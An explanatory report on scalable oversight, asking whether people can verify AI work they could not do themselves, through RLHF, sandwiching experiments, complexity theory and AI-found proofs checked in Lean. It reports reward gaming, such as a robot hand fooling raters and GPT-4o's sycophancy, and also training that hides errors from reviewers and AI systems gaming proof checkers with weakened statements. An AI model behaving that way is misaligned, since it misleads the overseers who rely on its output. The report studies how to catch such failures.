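# Can humans verify problems they cannot solve?

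## What it means to check an answer one could not find

People often have to accept or refuse work they could not have done themselves. A patient could not write a surgeon's plan for an operation or carry it out, but still decides whether the operation goes ahead. To decide, patients ask for explanations, get a second opinion, look up how earlier operations turned out, or trust the hospital that employs the surgeon.

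People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) are increasingly in the patient's position. AI systems write software, medical advice and scientific research that their overseers could not have produced, and someone still has to decide whether to use it. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares this with a 2016 definition, which concerns making good use of limited human oversight. The two definitions describe shortages of human ability and human attention respectively, and both matter here. In this report, the judge is the person or group who must decide whether the work is right or good,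 and the capability gap is the difference between what the system can do and what the judge can do.

AI systems now solve problems that no person had solved, including mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Some of these solutions come with proofs that a computer can check. Most AI output comes without such a proof, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight in those cases "bottoms out in human judgement".

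### Solving, verifying and judging

Solving a problem means producing the answer. A judge does not have to do that, but "checking" can mean any of three tasks, and a person may succeed at one and fail at another.

Verifying an answer means confirming that it is correct by a standard that does not depend on taste. A patient can verify that a treatment plan names the left knee and that the scan shows damage to that knee. Verification sometimes requires very little understanding of how the answer was reached. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gave the example of a chess spectator who cannot follow the winner's strategy but can still see who won.

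Comparing means choosing the better of two answers. A patient with plans from two surgeons may have good reason to prefer one without being able to verify either. People find comparisons fairly easy to make, which is one reason AI developers collect so many. But preferring one plan does not show that it is good, since both may be dangerous. The patient may also choose based on differences they can see, such as clarity and confidence, even though the plans also differ in ways they cannot see.

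Judging, in the narrower sense, means saying whether a piece of work is good for the judge's own purpose. A violinist and a retired teacher could rightly reach different verdicts on the same hand operation, and no surgeon could correct them about what they want from their hands. Leike gives the example of a smartphone buyer, who can tell which phone suits them far more easily than they could build one. But fitness for a purpose also depends on how the thing will perform later, and the buyer has no special authority on that. For example, nobody can tell in the shop whether a phone's battery will fail in two years.

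### Four kinds of capability gap

A system can be ahead of its judge in speed, knowledge, skill or the concepts it uses. Each of these advantages makes checking hard for a different reason.

With a gap in speed, the judge could check any one piece of the work but cannot check all of it in the time available. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a press report that a system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 proposed changes to its live software every week. If a careful review took half an hour, those changes would fill the working week of sixteen engineers. Approval takes one click, so shallow review becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. Shortening the review does not obviously help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small errors with large effects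 when given the step-by-step log of an AI agent that operates a computer, with summaries between the steps. In principle an organisation can spend money to close a gap in speed, by hiring more judges or checking a sample, though *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to such volumes.

A gap in knowledge is a missing fact, as when the patient doesn't know that a drug in the plan reacts badly with one they already take. The patient has to know to look for the interaction, and a plan that omits it doesn't show that anything is missing. So this gap can go unnoticed, even though it seems the easiest to close because the interaction is listed in reference books. The quickest place to ask is often the system whose plan the patient is checking.

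A judge can also lack skill. A club chess player knows every rule and sees the same board as a grandmaster, but still cannot tell why a move is strong, and no reference book can fix that. The player can wait for the result, which is why chess is easy to judge, but a patient wants to know whether an operation is the right choice before having it. A reviewer's skill may also direct attention to the wrong errors, because people learn to spot the mistakes that people make. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that builds a test for hidden scheming in another AI and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer would be unlikely to look for it.

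The gap is widest when an answer depends on concepts the checker lacks. A doctor of the 1830s could have understood an instruction to boil surgical instruments but could not have assessed the reason for it, because the germ theory of disease did not yet exist. The doctor could still have verified the advice by comparing deaths with and without boiling. Such a test is no use when the outcome arrives too late or a failure would do too much harm. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about this case. The argument that a very advanced AI system is safe may rest on ideas foreign to human thought, or on rules of thumb drawn from patterns across vast amounts of data, and people who cannot follow the argument cannot find the error in it.

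Most real cases mix these gaps, and the gaps change over time. Leike's main worry in the talk is that AI progress lets AI do harder and harder tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays roughly the same.

### What training on human ratings rewards

Human judgments determine which AI work gets used. Developers also use them to train AI systems, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so a judge's mistakes can let a wrong answer through and also affect later answers.

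OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example of training a program with human judgments. A simulated robot began by moving at random. Periodically, a person watched two short clips of it and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The program used these choices to estimate a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a score, and trained the robot to raise its score. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. When the researchers instead spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, they got a clumsier backflip. The method works very well for tasks like this, where the result is easy to recognise but hard to specify.

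In the same experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera. It only appeared to grasp the object, but the raters approved. The researchers noticed the trick, so they could fix the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

Chatbot developers use a similar procedure today. *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, by the journalist Joseph Cox (2026), describes contractors for OpenAI who read a real user's request, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise a set of ChatGPT replies. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 system card, the document it publishes with a new model, that paid workers still help improve its Claude models by choosing the responses they prefer.

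The arithmetic of the method shows why a small fault in the ratings can matter so much. Developers commonly turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the model gives the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ as

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so the scores record which answer people prefer and carry no information about whether either is correct. Training then pushes the AI system towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution to this trade-off, in which the trained system gives answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

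$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability of the answer before training and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a system's usual behaviour. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a correct one and a wrong one that sounds more confident, and raters prefer the wrong one in 60% of comparisons. The wrong answer then scores about 0.41 higher. Suppose also that the system gave the wrong answer 10% of the time before training. After training, it does so 46% of the time at $\beta = 5$ and 86% of the time at $\beta = 10$.

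Shapira and colleagues prove the general version: training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the untrained system's answers, that behaviour is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$. Training therefore amplifies a bias that comes from the ratings. They also find that moderate training does limited damage if the untrained system almost never gave the wrong answer, because there is little to amplify. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, and in their experiments the learned scores often favoured agreement.

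OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behavior to several changes combined, and says that user feedback probably amplified it. The company had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, while some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The user test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

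Careless raters do different harm from mistaken ones. A follow-up report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), describes contractors who broke the rules by using AI to do their work, and one, with experience at various AI companies, who either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. If half of all ratings were coin flips, the 60–40 preference in the example above would shrink to 55–45. The preferred answer would stay the same, and more ratings could make up for the weaker signal, but they would not correct an error that the raters share.

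Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to concentrate a system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, because training removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves, or even rewards, the rest. A reviewer who counts the errors they find will see the count fall whether the system has stopped making errors or has only stopped making visible ones. Developers can avoid this problem when a program can check the answer, as software tests and proof checkers do, because they can then reward correctness directly.

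### How to tell whether a judge was right

A false approval is a judge's acceptance of work that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI coding agent, 36 participants resolved the silent defect, a kind that gives no obvious sign, in only 10 of 36 first-round tasks. A false approval feels the same to the judge as a sound one, so neither the judge's confidence nor agreement among several judges is enough to measure how often false approvals happen. Researchers need to score the judge's verdicts against ground truth, the correct answer that they know independently of the judge.

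Overall accuracy can mislead even then. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves all of them scores 90% but catches none of the errors. Counting false approvals alone is not enough either, because a judge who rejects everything makes none. Shi and colleagues found a milder form of the accuracy problem in their study of 416 raters. With one kind of AI assistance, raters became more accurate overall but corrected fewer of the AI's own errors. The researchers could detect this only because they had required tasks with answer keys that were at least 90% accurate.

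Leike explains why such tasks are hard to find. A good test should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and have a known answer. But a real task that people cannot evaluate usually has no known answer.

One way around this is to use tasks that are too hard for the judge but not for everyone. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 under the name sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues set it out in detail the following year. The AI system's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the system with whatever method the researchers want to test, and they may not consult experts or anything experts have written. Experts only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and unreliable material, and clinicians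 then assess how well they did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software development, where non-experts describe the program they want and the system builds it.

Researchers have other sources of ground truth. Leike suggests planting a flaw in a good answer and seeing whether the judge finds it. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research problems whose solutions appeared after the AI system's training data ends. All these methods depend on somebody knowing the answer. A sandwiching experiment can show that lay people with the right help supervise a system as well as a doctor would. Researchers can only infer from that result whether doctors with the same help could supervise a system that is ahead of every doctor. The inference is weakest for the gap in concepts, where no expert knows more than the system and can grade the result.

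A judge who faces a capability gap has three main ways to verify an answer. The judge can check it directly, which works best when the answer is much easier to check than to find. The judge can get help from other AI systems, which point out flaws or argue against each other in a debate. Or many people can split the checking into pieces small enough for someone of ordinary ability, an approach called factored cognition.

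## Problems whose answers are easier to check than to find

Checking a finished sudoku takes far less time than solving it. Computer scientists have a precise theory of this difference, and it gives the best reason to think that people can verify answers they could not have found. The theory also shows how much this reasoning depends on the kind of question.

### P, NP and certificates

The theory studies how the work of answering yes-or-no questions grows as the questions get longer. An algorithm counts as fast if its number of steps on a question of length $n$ stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains every problem that a fast algorithm can solve.

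The class NP contains every problem for which a fast algorithm can check a "yes". This checker, $V$, takes the question $x$ together with a certificate $w$, which is extra information supplied with an answer that lets a judge confirm it with far less work than finding it took. A problem belongs to NP if there are a fast checker $V$ and a fixed polynomial $p$ such that, for every question $x$ of length $n$,

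$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(n) \text{ makes } V(x, w) \text{ accept}$$

The limit $p(n)$ keeps the certificate short enough to read. From left to right, the formula means that every true "yes" has a certificate, and from right to left, it means no certificate can make $V$ accept when the true answer is "no". A judge who runs $V$ therefore does not have to trust whoever supplied the certificate.

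Suppose a host must decide which of 100 people to invite to a party, subject to 400 conditions. Each condition names three people, for example "invite Ann, or leave out Ben, or invite Carl", and a guest list meets it if at least one of the three parts holds. The host wants to know whether any list meets all 400 conditions, a kind of puzzle that computer scientists call 3-SAT. With two choices for each person, there are $2^{100}$ possible lists, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that tested a billion lists a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But if someone hands the host a list that works, the host can check it by reading each condition once and looking for a part that holds. At ten seconds a condition, that takes just over an hour.

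Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains anything outside P. Most researchers believe it does, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. The party puzzle is as hard as any problem in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP.

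### How large the gap is

Some methods are faster than trying every list. By mid-2026, the best ones with a proven guarantee needed about $1.307^n$ steps for $n$ people, leaving aside smaller factors. For 100 people that is about $4 \times 10^{11}$ steps, which a computer can manage. For 1,000 people it is about $10^{116}$ steps, which no computer could complete, but a person could still check a list against 4,000 conditions in about eleven hours.

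Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. If it is true, better methods cannot keep lowering the base of 1.307 towards 1. The ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which implies only that no fixed power of $n$ is enough.

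AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, with proofs that a computer has checked. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's version in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog that Fortnow writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a factor that grows only as a power of the input's length, the running time is

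$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The $O$ omits a constant factor, but whatever its value, the exponent divided by $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any $c > 0$.

The number multiplying $n$ shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.13 for $2^{10000}$ variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate that its algorithm never does better than trying every possibility on inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

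P versus NP remains open. The new algorithm does not run in polynomial time, as P requires, because any fixed power $n^k$ can be written as $2^{k \log n}$, and $\log n$ is much smaller than the exponent in the algorithm's running time. The algorithm also does not help with every problem in NP. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for a short route through a set of cities. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the algorithm gives no speedup, and the best known method still takes roughly $2^n$ steps.

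The refutation did give people reason to trust estimates of the gap less. Researchers had shown that many other problems were hard by assuming ETH or a stronger version of it. Those problems may still be hard, but these arguments no longer establish it. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists other assumptions that were refuted in the same month. One concerned the problem of finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to zero. Checking a proposed triple takes one sum, but researchers widely believed that finding one took about $n^2$ steps. Anthropic disproved this by obtaining a method that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps, which for a million numbers saves about 1% of the steps if one ignores constants.

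Gasarch had drafted an explanation of these beliefs two years earlier. One reason it gave for each was that many people had looked for a better method and failed, which is weak evidence once AI systems start looking too. Gasarch thinks P ≠ NP has some further support, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would make every problem in NP easy. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after ETH was disproved, then raising it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

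The host can check a guest list in an hour whether or not P = NP, so the question matters less to a judge than it might seem. A proof that P = NP would mean that, in principle, the host could also have found the list with a fast algorithm.

### Answers with no short certificate

The definition of NP guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". If a system tells the host that no guest list meets all the conditions, it can't prove this by showing a million lists that fail, and a complete record of the search would be far too long to read. For some puzzles there is a short proof, such as a handful of conditions that contradict one another, but nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that works for every impossible puzzle, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

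A claim that a solution is the best possible is also hard to check, because it implies that no better solution exists. A driver can confirm that a delivery route is 500 kilometres long by adding up the distances, but to confirm that it is the shortest, the driver has to rule out every shorter route. Similarly, the surgeon can show the patient evidence that an operation works, but it is much harder to show that no better treatment exists.

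Some claims of this kind do have short certificates. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, by the mathematician John D. Cook, gives the example of linear programming, the problem of getting the most out of limited resources when every quantity simply adds up. Suppose a bakery earns £3 on a loaf and £2 on a cake. A loaf takes one oven slot and two kilograms of flour, a cake takes one slot and one kilogram, and the bakery has 10 slots and 16 kilograms. A system recommends 6 loaves and 4 cakes, which earn £26. If $x$ is the number of loaves and $y$ the number of cakes, the limits are

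$$x + y \le 10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2x + y \le 16$$

Adding the two limits gives $3x + 2y \le 26$. The left side is what the bakery earns, so it cannot earn more than £26 under any plan. The certificate is the instruction to add the limits, and a baker who could not have found the plan can follow it. Every linear programming problem that has a best solution has a certificate like this, although the limits usually need multiplying by suitable numbers first.

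Prime numbers are another case. Anyone can show that a large number is not prime by giving two smaller numbers that multiply to it. A quick way to show that a number is prime is less obvious, since that means ruling out every possible factor, but mathematicians have found certificates for this too. So they may later find certificates for other claims that have no known certificate today.

### When producing is easy and checking is impossible

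John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that P ≠ NP would give no reason to expect checking solutions to be easier than finding them in general. NP is by definition the set of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would mean only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check.

The counterexample concerns computer programs, some of which halt, meaning that they finish, while others run forever. Writing a program that halts is easy, and one that prints "hello" will do. But no method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and looping forever if it is "halts". The method would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave, so it cannot exist.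 Running a program and waiting will eventually show that it halts, if it does, but cannot show that it runs forever, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

In the comments on Wentworth's argument, one reader replied that a judge does not have to decide whether each program halts. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a judge who wants a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The judge can send it back and ask for a program whose halting is easy to see, such as one with no loops and no calls to itself.

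Another reader pointed out that the producer in Wentworth's example supplies no certificate. The effect is clearer with semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Anyone with a computer can make one with 2,000 digits. Someone who sees only the number would probably have to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime, and factoring a number that large is practically impossible. But whoever made the number already has the two primes, and anyone given those primes can check it quickly.

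Wentworth answered that this works only if the judge can tell which cases are unclear. Someone who wants to deceive the judge will look for a program that looks like it obviously halts but doesn't. Computer security has this problem, because an attacker needs only one weakness, so a defender has to rule out all of them. Wentworth therefore thinks it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a given piece of software is secure.

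The first reader agreed about arbitrary software but thought it mattered less than Wentworth supposed, because a claim that software has a particular flaw is usually easy to check. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and this reader found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice the cases where this doesn't work, so not having seen any proves little. The reader suggested looking for such cases where the truth can be established another way. If nobody can follow an expert's explanation of a weakness, for example, the expert can still prove it exists by breaking into the system. A third commenter objected that fixing one flaw after another never establishes that none are left. In the terms used above, a flaw is a certificate that the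 software is unsafe, but there may be no certificate that it is safe.

Wentworth is right that no general law makes checking easier than producing, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish one. But the halting example does not show that a judge will ever need a program whose halting they cannot confirm. A judge who can decide what to accept can avoid the impossible task by rejecting any work that lacks a clear certificate, but this would mean rejecting some good work too. For example, a judge who accepted only programs without loops would reject nearly all useful software. Neither side showed how much useful work would pass a more sensible rule, or how often a judge would be tricked into accepting work that only appears to pass, and answering those questions requires experiments.

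A theorem about programs seems at first to contradict Wentworth. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) compare program analysis with verification in *Program analysis is harder than verification*. Program analysis means discovering true statements about what a program does, such as "this account balance never goes below zero". Verification means checking a statement that someone else has proposed. They require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never approves a false statement, though it may fail to confirm a true one.

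They prove that analysis is strictly harder than verification when there are infinitely many possible statements, and that the two are equivalent when there are finitely many. In the finite case, an analyser can run the verifier on each possible statement in turn and keep the ones that pass. This result concerns what a program can do given unlimited time, so it doesn't address speed. By the same standard, finding a guest list is no harder than checking one, because the number of possible lists, $2^{100}$, is finite.

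The theorem and the halting example are compatible because they are about different tasks. Wentworth lets the producer choose any program, including an easy one. In program analysis, the program is given, and the hard part is finding out something true about it. People who delegate work to an AI system usually give it a fixed problem too, so their situation is closer to program analysis in this respect. But the system often chooses how to solve the problem, and it may choose a solution that is hard to check.

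### Why AI may get good at checkable tasks first

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This is because a system trained by trial and error improves by making many attempts and learning from the score each one gets. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

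Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks how good the solution really is.
5. It is easy to rank solutions from worse to better.

The party puzzle meets the first four, and one could try to meet the fifth by counting how many of the puzzle's conditions a list satisfies. A computer meets the second and third much better than a person does. A host who needs an hour to check each list can still judge one list soundly, but could not score the millions of attempts that training may require. A task can therefore be easy enough for a person to check but still poorly suited to training AI.

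Other tasks are no easier for people to check than to do. Wei notes that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing that everyone should eat only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether the diet is healthy takes years. Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. That seems too generous, because a layperson can see that the photographs load but can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely.

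As evidence for the prediction, Wei notes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But Wei also says that hard-to-check benchmarks tend not to become popular, so the record contains few cases in which AI could have done well on a hard-to-check task. It is also hard to say what would count against the prediction, since an easily checked task that AI has failed to solve might be impossible. Easy checking may help greatly in training, but it doesn't make every problem easy to solve. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026) that the model behind OpenAI's October 2026 release of solutions to 372 open problems solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

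People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem in seconds. Reading someone else's code is slow, but a good set of tests can check any number of programs written for the same task. The judge then relies on the person who wrote the tests to have thought of the right cases.

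## Mathematical proofs found by AI and how people checked them

Mathematics is the clearest case of people verifying what they could not solve, because a valid proof settles a question permanently. But when AI systems settled long-open problems in 2026, people checked the answers in quite different ways. Some recalculated a few numbers, some read a long argument, and some had a computer check the argument and read only the statement of the theorem.

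### A counterexample that fits on three lines

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of a point, into another list by adding and multiplying. The map is invertible if the starting point can always be worked out from the result, so a map that gives the same result for two starting points is not invertible.

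Close to any point, such a map acts almost like a simple stretch or turn. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes there. If it is not zero, different starting points close enough to that point give different results. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map must be invertible. With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero slope is a sloping straight line.

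In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables, found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. The announcement was the social media post that gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example two days later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Tao's blog. The map turns the point $(x, y, z)$ into the point $(F_1, F_2, F_3)$, where

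$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

To see that the map is not invertible, start with the point $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$. Every term that contains $x$ or $y$ as a factor vanishes, and the result is $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Now take the point $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$. Here $xy = -\tfrac32$, so $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, and

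$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14\\
F_2 &= -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0\\
F_3 &= 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The result is the same point as before. A third starting point, $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, also leads there.

The checker must also confirm that the Jacobian determinant never changes. This means writing a table with three rows and three columns, in which each row holds the rates at which one of the $F$s changes as $x$, $y$ or $z$ changes alone, and then computing the determinant of the table. Wherever $x = 0$, this gives

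$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 3yz+7y^3 & 8y & 1\\ 3z+12y^2 & 1 & 0\\ 2 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = -2$$

whatever $y$ and $z$ are. For other values of $x$ the entries are longer and many terms have to cancel, but the answer is still $-2$. It is possible to do this by hand, and a computer algebra program does it in moments. The author of Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*, who had set the conjecture as a homework problem in 2018, checked the counterexample with a few lines of code.

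Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Its formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18 in three variables, which has 1,330 coefficients. All of them except the constant must come out as zero, and this imposes 1,329 conditions. A general map of degree seven has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of its three formulas. With so many more conditions than coefficients, Tao thinks that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. (Tao's post puts the number of conditions at 1,299, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

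Other people repeated the check by machine. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a program called Isabelle and noted that checks in another program, Lean, had appeared on the day of the announcement.

### When the answer is a long argument

Tom Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a test for AI systems out of 68 conjectures that interested Paul Erdős. They explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so solving them doesn't produce an object that people can test.

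The unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946, is an example. It concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. More precisely, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ it stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. No single arrangement of points can refute this, because the conjecture concerns what happens as $n$ grows without limit. A disproof has to describe arrangements for larger and larger $n$ and prove that they all contain enough pairs.

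OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had found such a disproof. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified it. Unlike someone checking the Jacobian map, they had to check that each step of an argument followed from earlier steps or from known results.

Others later checked the proof independently. In June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced a version that a computer could check down to the axioms of mathematics. The company Logical Intelligence also reports in *Aleph Prover* that it completed one. So the nine were right about the proof, which settled a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 80 years. But they were specialists giving a famous problem their full attention, and most proofs get much less attention.

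Even that much attention is sometimes not enough to verify a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. The proof combined some 250 pages of text with about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for about four years. They found no fatal error and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but they could not certify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005. According to the essay *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied*, the proof involved too much software for people to verify.

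Hales's referees knew what they had not checked, but a reader can also finish a false proof and believe it. In *Gödel Test* (2025), Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi gave GPT-5 five new problems from their own field, combinatorial optimisation. The model produced nearly correct proofs for three of them. Its arguments for the other two looked convincing at first, and the researchers found the serious flaws only when they examined the details. Current models are far stronger, so this failure rate is a poor guide to how often they fail. The study is still relevant because it shows that even experts who had chosen the problems themselves could have approved a false proof after a quick reading.

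Reading proofs carefully also takes a lot of expert time. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved but not published. The organisers needed thirty expert referees for 39 AI-written submissions, with two or three referees on each. The referees judged originality and clarity as well as correctness, and the whole process must be repeated for every new system.

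### What a proof checker leaves to people

Because the referees had doubts, Hales set out to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, one that spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that in practice a computer has to check them. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the proof took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. It was completed in 2014 and confirmed the theorem.

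Lean is the proof checker mathematicians use most today. Someone states the theorem in Lean's language, and then a person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language, often using small programs that fill in routine steps. Lean expands the proof into elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Suppose a proof has established that every multiple of four is even and that 12 is a multiple of four. The kernel accepts "12 is even" as the next step because a rule of logic allows applying a general statement to a particular case. It rejects "13 is even" because no rule derives it from those two facts.

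A formal proof is therefore a certificate that the kernel can check, whoever wrote it. These certificates can be very long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI had written in 11 days. The mathematician who writes for Xena, the blog of a project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, tried to check the proof, but the check quickly ran out of memory. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), completing it took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

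The kernel is itself software and may contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and similar programs in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several checkers written by different people, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, also wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability. Mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not seen an AI system exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics unless it was asked to, though some people had worried that this would happen.

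An AI system could cheat more easily by proving a similar but simpler theorem, adding the conclusion as an assumption, or changing a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a program called Comparator, which keeps its own copy of the statement and everything it depends on. Comparator accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly that statement from Lean's three standard axioms.

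None of this tells anyone whether the statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a two-line piece of Lean code that defines something called "FermatsLastTheorem". It says that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

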